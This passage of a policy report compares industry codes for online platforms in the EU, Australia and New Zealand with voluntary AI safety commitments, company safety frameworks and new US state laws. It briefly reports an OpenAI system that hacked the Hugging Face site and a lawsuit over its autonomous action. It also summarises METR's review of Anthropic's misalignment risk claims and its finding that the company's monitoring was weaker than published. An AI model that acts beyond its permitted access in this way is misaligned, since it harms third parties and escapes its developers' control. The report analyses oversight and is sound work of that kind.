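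None of these grounds depended on whether X had signed the code or whether any post was true. The code also covers advertising archives and researchers' access to data, but the Commission could rely on duties in the Act itself. Each breach was also fairly easy to prove from outside. A researcher can look up an advertisement in the archive and see what is missing, while it is much harder to prove that a platform's measures against disinformation are inadequate. The case therefore supports the view that precise duties are enforceable, but it doesn't show what would happen to a company that replaced fact-checkers with something weaker.

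In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed corrective measures, as *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026) reported. X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support its case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was ready to defend its decision in court. The case shows other platforms that the Commission will fine a large American company, but that the process is long and the company may have its government's help.

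### No definition of success

In March 2026 the platforms published their first reports since the code's recognition, covering July to December 2025. The reports include chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections, and data on the measures each platform has taken. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for platforms that adhere to its commitments. But a company that has dropped half of its measures is now assessed only on the rest.

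Outside auditors' reports are also available, though few people will read them. Scott and Jahangir describe the audits and risk assessments as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to help people search them.

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels research organisation that has long doubted the value of a voluntary code, makes the most basic criticism. It argued in July 2026 that nobody had ever defined what would count as success or failure. The platforms report how many labels they applied and how many posts or accounts they removed, which are measures of activity. Preventing ten harmful incidents is an excellent result if only ten would have happened, but a poor one if a hundred would have. EU DisinfoLab wants to know whether the people who spread disinformation are losing reach, income and influence. It also notes that EU countries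 had approved the Council of Europe's criteria, which ask for defined targets, months before they adopted the DSA.

This criticism is largely correct. The hate speech code's target is low, but testers can check it, and the public can see when a company misses it. The disinformation code has no comparable target. EU DisinfoLab also says that the code has no means of holding platforms to account, which was true before July 2025 but is now an exaggeration, because the audits apply. But auditors need a standard, and the code does not say what share of users should see a fact-check or how quickly platforms should remove a network of fake accounts.

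The 2022 code provided for structural indicators to measure its overall effect. A first set has appeared, but when the Commission and the board of regulators recognised the code in February 2025, they were still asking the signatories to put the indicators into practice.

In principle, independent checkers could measure outcomes. They could draw a random sample of the posts that people in one country saw during a month, judge which were false, and calculate their share of all views. Suppose that over a year the share stayed at 2% on one platform and fell from 6% to 3% on another. The public would learn more from those figures than from all the label counts together, although the figures wouldn't prove that the code caused the improvement. The platforms would have to supply the sample, and would presumably be reluctant to publish figures that allow such comparisons.

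### The case for the code

Defenders answer that a numerical target for disinformation would be dangerous. People often dispute whether a claim is false, and a company that had to reduce "false" content by a fixed percentage would be tempted to delete lawful opinions. Experts who spoke to Jahangir stressed that the code and the DSA aim to reduce the risks that platforms create, without requiring them to remove content. This is a good reason not to set deletion quotas, but it doesn't justify withholding figures on how many people saw a fact-check, or how much advertising money reached websites that the platforms themselves had classed as deceptive.

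Self-reporting under the code has also given outsiders information they could use to check how a law was working. The DSA entitles researchers to apply for access to platforms' public data. According to Democracy Reporting International, the code's reports have been the only source of figures on how many researchers applied and how many the platforms accepted. The reports include these figures because one of the code's indicators covers them.

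A further benefit is regular contact between platforms and their critics. During elections, fact-checkers and other groups can send urgent warnings to platforms through a rapid response system. In *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, its own account of 2024, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback says that the system offered "a window of transparency" into how platforms made decisions, and that this was partly why it stepped up its monitoring of the election campaign. Democracy Reporting International says that such contacts have led platforms to make timely decisions against disinformation.

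An official review of the 2024 European Parliament elections also found that platforms responded well to warnings, according to Agence Europe's *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation*. The evidence does not show why, since the code, the fear of fines and the election guidelines the Commission had issued under the DSA a few months earlier were all influencing platforms at the same time. The review could not link changes at companies such as Meta directly to the guidelines.

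Some of the code's commitments go further than the law. WhatsApp and Messenger accepted measures to limit the mass forwarding of messages, although private messaging is in principle outside the DSA's scope. Each service dropped only three measures in 2025. Critics who want the Commission to concentrate on enforcing the DSA would need another way to cover these services.

The code continues to attract new members. In October 2026 the French group QuotaClimat joined at the Commission's invitation, becoming the first signatory to specialise in climate information (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). But the number of signatories is a poor guide to the code's strength. It rose from 34 in June 2022 to 40 in January 2025, while the platforms gave up almost a third of their measures and X left. Most of the newcomers monitor or advise the platforms,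 so their joining can't make up for promises that platforms have withdrawn.

The withdrawals also affect people outside the EU. Colette Wahlqvist of International Media Support, a Danish organisation that helps journalists, told Jahangir that Moldova and Ukraine relied heavily on the code when negotiating with platforms, because the DSA does not protect them. When a platform drops a commitment, the Commission can still ask what it is doing instead. The Moldovan and Ukrainian governments cannot do this, and they lose one of the few texts they could hold the company to.

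## Australia's registered codes and New Zealand's voluntary one

The platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code could drop commitments they disliked, and the Commission could only object afterwards. Australia left its botnet code voluntary, but for illegal and age-restricted material it let a regulator reject an inadequate code and write binding rules instead. Platforms in New Zealand launched a code in 2022 that no public body could reject or enforce.

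### How a draft becomes binding

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines and hosting. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, asks trade associations to write a code for their section. The associations must consult her and give the public at least 30 days to comment. She registers the code if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards".

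According to eSafety's *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), the Commissioner cannot write or amend a code herself. If a draft is inadequate, she can issue an industry standard instead, after a public consultation. Parliament can disallow a standard but not a code.

A registered code binds every company in its section of the industry that serves people in Australia, including foreign companies and those that did not help draft it or sign it. If a company breaks the code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply, and ignoring that direction can bring a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

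### The two refusals of 2023

The first codes dealt with the worst material, such as CSAM and terrorist propaganda. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, requested them in April 2022. Six associations submitted eight drafts that November, received her objections in February 2023 and sent revised versions in March. On 31 May she accepted the five covering social media, internet providers, app stores, hosting companies and equipment makers. She refused two and postponed her decision on search engines.

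One refused code covered apps, websites and file storage services such as Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's OneDrive. The other covered messaging, dating services and online games. Both exempted some services that offenders use from having to look for copies of known CSAM. The first exempted file storage, and the second exempted e-mail and some partially encrypted messaging.

The associations cited privacy and differences between services. The Commissioner replied that matching files against hashes does not involve anyone reading them, and that more than 200 organisations already used one such tool, PhotoDNA. That is a good answer for services that can compare a customer's files with a list of hashes, but a weaker one for end-to-end encrypted messages, which the provider cannot read. eSafety said in its *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* that companies could take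 useful steps without weakening encryption.

The draft also fell short of the voluntary principles against child sexual abuse that Apple, Dropbox, Google, Mega and Microsoft had already endorsed, according to eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023). As with the EU's disinformation code, the industry offered less once somebody could enforce its promises. However, a trade association also writes for small companies that never endorsed the principles, so the large ones may not have changed their minds.

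Another objection was that, under the first draft, a website could comply by publishing a policy against illegal material and never applying it. The second draft still excused file storage services that considered themselves unable to review what customers stored. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the refusal argued that such a service could at least make enquiries or warn the customer.

The five accepted codes took effect in December 2023, but the two standards that replaced the refused codes did not take effect until December 2024. This gave the companies that had resisted scanning an extra year without binding rules. Parliament had wanted codes within six months and any standards within twelve. Counting from the Commissioner's first request, the codes took 20 months to take effect and the standards took 32.

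### What the accepted social media code requires

Social media companies assess their own risk, which places them in one of three tiers. Those in the top two must remove child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material within 24 hours of identifying it. The top tier, which is meant for services with more than 3 million users in Australia and 30 million worldwide, must also search for known material, invest in ways of finding new images and report to the regulator every year.

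Dutch hosts agreed on the same 24-hour limit in 2018, but no regulator could enforce it. The Australian rule is backed by penalties, though the 24 hours start only when the company identifies the material. The annual reports include the amount removed, which measures activity. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for this code concedes that letting companies classify themselves creates some uncertainty. A company that falls between two tiers must accept the stricter one.

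### Generative AI and the search engine code

The associations wrote their first draft of the search engine code before the big search companies announced that they would build generative AI into their products. By May 2023 the Commissioner thought the code was no longer fit for purpose, because an AI feature could produce illegal images as well as find them. She asked for a new version within four weeks. The associations submitted one in July and another in August, and she approved the code in September.

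The final search code covers any AI feature of a search engine. Companies must take appropriate steps to keep CSAM out of AI-written answers, reduce the risks from synthetic material and tell users when they are dealing with AI. Before adding a feature that significantly increases the risk, they must review it and take reasonable steps to limit that risk. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the code treats AI-generated images as illegal on the same terms as other images.

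Without these rules, a code that the industry could have adopted on its own would probably have taken effect, at least at first. The Commissioner got them in only about three months because the drafting was already under way. If the companies had announced their plans a year later, she would have faced a code already in force.

### Chatbots and the second set of codes

In July 2024 the Commissioner requested codes to keep children away from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Most of this is legal for adults. The associations submitted drafts in February and March 2025. In April she told them that none was good enough. She registered three codes in June, for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers.

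In the remaining six codes, she wanted stronger rules on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. School nurses had given her office anecdotal reports of ten-year-olds who spent up to five hours a day with chatbots, sometimes in sexual conversations. The drafts covered stand-alone companions but not those inside messaging and social media services, according to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025). She said she would write a standard if the industry did not improve its drafts, and she registered the six codes in September.

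The rules for AI companions took effect in March 2026. A service that adds a chatbot must assess how likely children are to use it to generate age-restricted material. If the risk is high, the service must check users' ages, for example by estimating age from a face or matching photo identification. If the risk is lower, it can instead use technology that prevents the chatbot from generating such material. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says that companions that can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm content must confirm that a user is an adult before giving access to it.

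### What the power to refuse changed in the texts

| Subject | Earlier industry draft | After the Commissioner objected |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Those who ordinarily live in Australia | Anyone using the service in Australia |
| High-risk websites' investment in detection | Known CSAM only | New images as well |
| File storage | No duty to detect known CSAM | No change, so she refused the code |
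| Search engines | No specific rules for generative AI | Rules for AI answers and synthetic images |
| AI companions | Gaps for messaging and social media | Risk assessments, and age checks where the risk is high |

Much of this comes from the regulator, which has an interest in showing that it made a difference. But the drafts are public, and the changes closely follow its written objections.

The second set needed no standards. One explanation is that the industry had learned in 2023 that the Commissioner would carry out her threat. She had also published suggested measures at the start. Britain, Ireland and several American states were adopting their own age checks too, which lowered the extra cost of complying in Australia.

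The power may also have had less effect in practice than on paper. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* acknowledges that the codes adopt practices already in use at many major services. Google, for example, already filtered search results when its systems suggested a user was under 18. The main change for such companies is that they can no longer freely abandon these practices. The codes demand more of companies that had done nothing.

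### Who is responsible for the text?

Before the age-restricted codes took effect, the Senate opened an inquiry into the search engine code, which requires age checks for logged-in users. The industry formally writes the codes, as eSafety stressed, but the Commissioner chose the subjects, published suggestions and could reject any draft that ignored them. The industry can in turn attribute the codes to her demands. Parliament has no vote on the codes, and an administrative tribunal can review her refusal of a code but not her decision to register one.

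Critics of the EU's hate speech code had a similar worry, but Australia's procedure has more safeguards. The Act requires public consultation, and the associations invited more than 250 interested parties to comment on the second set of codes. But an adult who objects to an age check has fewer ways to challenge a registered code than a company has to challenge a refusal to register one.

### Enforcement and results by late 2026

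One of the first enforcement cases arose under a standard rather than a code. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company that ran "nudify" services, which use AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. In response, the company withdrew the services from Australia that November, but this did not help people in other countries.

The evidence on the large platforms is less encouraging. In July 2026, more than two and a half years after the social media code took effect, the regulator reported serious gaps in how Apple, Meta, Google and others detected sexual extortion and CSAM (Stanciuc, *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse*, 2026). The regulator had received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026) reports that many platforms had declined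 to use tools that recognise the scripts extortionists follow. These gaps do not prove a breach, since the code's firmest detection duty concerns known images. Most of the complaints also seem to fall outside the codes on CSAM, because men aged 18 to 24 were the most affected. That October the Commissioner was still threatening further penalties (The Queenslander, *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards*, 2026).

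The effect of the age-restricted codes will be hard to measure because Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025, only 17 days before the first of them. Before the codes took effect, a survey by the regulator found that 19% of children aged 10 to 15 had seen sexual images or videos online in the past year. If a repeat of the survey found a lower figure, the fall could be due to the codes, the ban or both.

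Parliament has since passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026, which requires online services to assess and reduce risks themselves and to write risk assessments every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). Users can sue, and fines can reach 5% of worldwide revenue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The government's September 2026 draft included a schedule repealing the codes and standards. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* says the duty should replace them after a transition.

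The codes have still influenced what the new law covers. During the bill's passage, the lower house extended the bill's definition of harm to include chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The 2025 codes covered what companion chatbots show or say to children, but not children's dependence on them.

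### Australia's voluntary code on misinformation

The Digital Industry Group (DIGI), a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok, helped write the binding codes and also runs a voluntary one. In 2019 the government asked the platforms for a code on false information, and DIGI launched the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation in February 2021. Signatories choose which optional commitments to accept, and they publish yearly reports. Later in 2021 DIGI added an independent committee to hear complaints from the public that a signatory had broken its commitments.

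The committee's best-known case concerned X, which removed the option for Australian users to report posts as political misinformation shortly before a national referendum in 2023. The campaign group Reset.Tech Australia complained, and X did not respond to the committee. That November the committee found a serious breach and withdrew X's status as a signatory, the strongest sanction it had. The procedure worked as designed, but expulsion released X from the commitments it had broken.

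A government bill would have given the communications regulator powers much like the eSafety Commissioner's, including registering codes on misinformation and writing standards if the codes failed. Opponents feared that platforms would delete lawful opinions to avoid fines. The government abandoned the bill in November 2024 because it could not get it through the Senate. A power to refuse codes is much harder to obtain where people disagree about what counts as harm. Hardly anyone defends CSAM, and the rules on pornography mainly restrict children, but misinformation rules affect what adults can say about politics.

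### New Zealand's code

In July 2022 Meta, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Twitter signed the Aotearoa New Zealand Code of Practice for Online Safety and Harms. They promised their "best efforts" to reduce harmful content, give users more control, be more open and support independent research. The code divides these commitments into 45 measures, and a company can opt out of any it considers irrelevant to its products.

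The signatories paid for the code and chose its administrator, which assesses their yearly reports and handles complaints. Netsafe, an online safety organisation, had helped draft the code but withdrew as administrator to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The companies replaced it with NZTech, a trade association whose members included Google and the cloud business of Amazon, which owns the signatory Twitch.

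*Platforms Are Testing Self-Regulation in New Zealand* (Barnes, Barraclough and Robins, 2022) objected mainly to the administrator's lack of power. The administrator had no explicit right to demand information beyond what a company put in its report, so a company might satisfy the reporting duty by filling in the template. It could criticise a company publicly only after giving notice and consulting it. An oversight committee, which included company representatives, could join the administrator in removing a repeat offender, but had no greater access to information.

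The New Zealand code's wording made matters worse, because almost nobody could prove that a company had not made its best efforts. The Australian Commissioner had objected to this kind of problem in 2023, when she refused to accept policies that companies had no duty to apply, but nobody in New Zealand had the power to send the text back.

Barnes and colleagues thought the code could be useful as one part of a larger system, and it expressly gave way to any future law. They also thought it was unlikely to delay regulation, because the government was already reviewing its rules for online content. But a new government ended that review in 2024 without legislating. The change of government explains this better than the code does, though the companies kept a voluntary code and no longer faced the most immediate threat of a binding one.

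The code's first commitment is to reduce the prevalence of harmful content, but its yearly reports describe the companies' policies and practices. The administrator cannot investigate beyond those reports, so it cannot establish whether New Zealanders now see less harmful content.

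## Voluntary AI safety commitments since 2023

The companies that build the most capable AI models began signing joint safety promises in 2023. These promises resemble New Zealand's code more than Australia's, because no public body could reject their wording or punish a company for breaking them. Three US states have since written parts of the promises into law, and a federal agency is investigating two of the companies.

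### What the companies signed

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour before a model's release (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that let anyone who copies them run a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on each model, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

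The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later, and the signatories include developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders could check whether each company had met the deadline.

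In September 2026 the White House obtained a third set of commitments, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. An OpenAI system had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the incident had revived calls for regulation. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. They promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to test them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*,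 found no mechanism for enforcing the accord.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals under the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, but the standards for the controls are not due until January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will therefore choose auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

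The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Only five of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul are on the Paris lists.

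Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, but the companies promised less than they did in Seoul. They agreed to disclose known risks and support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training. They don't have to state what would make them use these mechanisms, whereas in Seoul they agreed to set out their limits in advance.

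| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, including Apple from 2024 | 20, including four later ones | 6 | 9 or 10 |
| Easiest promise to check | Report on each new model | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Build shutdown mechanisms |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | Auditors whom the companies hire | Nobody, though companies support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
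| Some absences | xAI, all Chinese developers | Apple, DeepSeek | Microsoft, Amazon | Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI |

The firms missing from the internet codes were usually small and careless. The companies missing from the last two columns are some of the largest in the AI industry, and most of them have signed another pledge. They seem to choose between pledges more than they avoid them altogether.

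### Scoring the White House signatories

No official body assessed compliance with the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first full assessment of all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the three indicators for protecting model weights are whether a company describes its cybersecurity for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

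For each company and indicator, the research team looked for documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. The company got one point if these showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
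| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | 83% |
| Google | 80% |
| Meta, Amazon | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Salesforce | about 47% (implied by the group averages) |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 52%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for developers of advanced AI. Wang and colleagues put their average at 74%, but the six scores listed for them average 77%, so one of those scores is probably wrong. Correcting it would move the overall average by only a point. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 43%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act on their promises, so the researchers suspect the gap arose because the promises suited the first group's business better.

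Results varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 17% on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored more than two points out of three. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Eight scored zero there, which is surprising because a reward works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving an official institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

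The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but it is inflated because many companies received the points without making models that produce sound or images. The seven that do make such models averaged 84%. Points for marking content they don't produce also raise the weaker companies' totals. A company with 11 of 30 points, four of them for such content, would score 37% overall but 27% (7 of 26) on the points that apply to it.

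### What a score from public documents misses

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no evidence of action, though the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. Secrecy about how model weights are protected may even be sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues answer that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so others could presumably publish as much without weakening their security. That is a fair answer for the large developers, but the commitments were worded the same for every signatory, and a zero on weights is not very informative about a company that hardly develops its own models.

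The method also errs in the companies' favour. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for having somewhere to share information because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, whether or not they shared anything there.

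The scores also can't show what the commitments changed, because the best performers may have been doing most of these things already. The botnet codes have the same problem. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. They also want more precise promises, aimed at companies in a particular part of the industry. The results describe the end of 2024 and shouldn't be read as a ranking of these companies today.

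An earlier check was more favorable to the companies but had weaker evidence. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming, marking content and safety research, and less progress on sharing information and public reporting. Its findings broadly agree with those of the later check, even though that one relied on the companies' documents rather than their answers.

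### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise was easier to assess, since a company either had a published framework by February 2025 or did not. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025): those of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR counted none from the other eight signatories, among them IBM, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

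Sixty per cent is a mediocre result for a promise to publish a document. But there is better evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect than that the White House ones did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments did not prompt those. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the week before the Paris summit or as it opened, and it is hard to see why six companies would have chosen that week without the deadline. xAI published only a draft by then and did not adopt a final version until August.

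The content of the frameworks is less impressive. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve would score 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify which model capabilities would make them pause development. The criteria are demanding, and AI developers lack the decades of accident data that airlines have. But the Seoul signatories had promised to define the point at which risk becomes intolerable, so the missing thresholds fall short of their own commitment.

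Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. That August, *Time* reported, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. No one had the authority to rule on that accusation, whereas an administrator like the one for New Zealand's code could at least have received a complaint.

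### How firms rewrote their promises

A company can change its own safety framework. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. TikTok attached a similar condition to its fact-checking measures under the EU's disinformation code.

Anthropic went further in its first framework, from September 2023, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version commits it to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, publish regular reports on its models' risks, and delay development if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

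Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might leave the world less safe, because developers who took less care would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic added that tests of dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results, so it is hard to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped.

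The first reason is the free-rider problem from the three-firm example, and it describes the incentives accurately. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if a company keeps it when pausing hurts its business. The new condition is also weak, because a company that is second in the race, or thinks it might be, never has to delay. The argument about ambiguous tests is stronger, though it would support clearer thresholds as much as looser ones.

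To its credit, Anthropic published and explained the change, so critics could see exactly what it had given up. Developers that never promised to pause attracted much less criticism. But Anthropic had also promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep within its limits, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether the new policy is compatible with that promise.

The criticism peaked as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the computer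 scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so they are unlikely to share a single complaint about Anthropic's policy. The statement is good evidence that withdrawing a safety promise damages a company's reputation somewhat. It is unknown whether the company also loses customers or investors, and Visa and Mastercard's pressure on Pornhub suggests that such losses are what would change a company's behaviour.

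### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One check in 2026 went beyond public documents. Anthropic's risk report claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR examined that section and published its findings on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

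METR's best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, they will become less safe as those abilities grow, which has been happening fast.

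METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A method like Wang and colleagues' could not have found this, because it relies on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic would probably have scored well on a question about whether it monitors its models.

Anthropic deserves credit for opening itself to a reviewer that then published unflattering results. Platforms mostly did not do this under the EU's disinformation code until the law required audits. However, the review covers one section of one company's report, and it needed Anthropic's consent. The auditors under the September accord could make such checks routine if they get similar access and can publish what they find. As worded, the accord commits the companies to hiring auditors and having board committees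 read the auditors' reports.

### California and New York turn frameworks into duties

Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and that Congress is deadlocked, so states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

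These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The framework must explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models. Eleven of the 16 White House signatories had scored zero on that subject. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

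The law thus leaves companies to write their own promises but makes it illegal to ignore them. This form of co-regulation covers large developers whether or not they signed any voluntary commitments. Its weak point is the wording of the frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the passage was ambiguous. A regulator can enforce a vague rule only as far as a court accepts the regulator's reading, and the company writes the next version of the rule.

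Private plaintiffs have also started to use the Act. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face hack cites it to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself on the grounds that its system acted autonomously.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law, and large developers must register with the state by that day and publish a framework. All developers of models above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Companies may report more frankly if competitors and journalists can't read the details, but the state could protect the details and still publish a yearly count.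 Without one, nobody outside the state government will be able to tell whether incidents are becoming more common.

A first violation of New York's RAISE Act can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These are small sums for companies that spend billions on data centres, and far less than the 10% of worldwide revenue that Ofcom can fine a platform. New York opened registration on 10 November 2026, and a week later its attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. All three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).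 Companies had already promised similar measures in Washington and Seoul.

The same companies face stricter rules in the EU, under the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In the United States, Congress could still override state laws, and some members have tried to do so.

### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

The second American route needs no new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company tells customers that outside experts test every new model before release, and then releases one untested, the FTC can treat the false statement as deception even though no federal law requires the tests. It has used this power on privacy promises for decades. Facebook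 settled such a case in 2011 by accepting an order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

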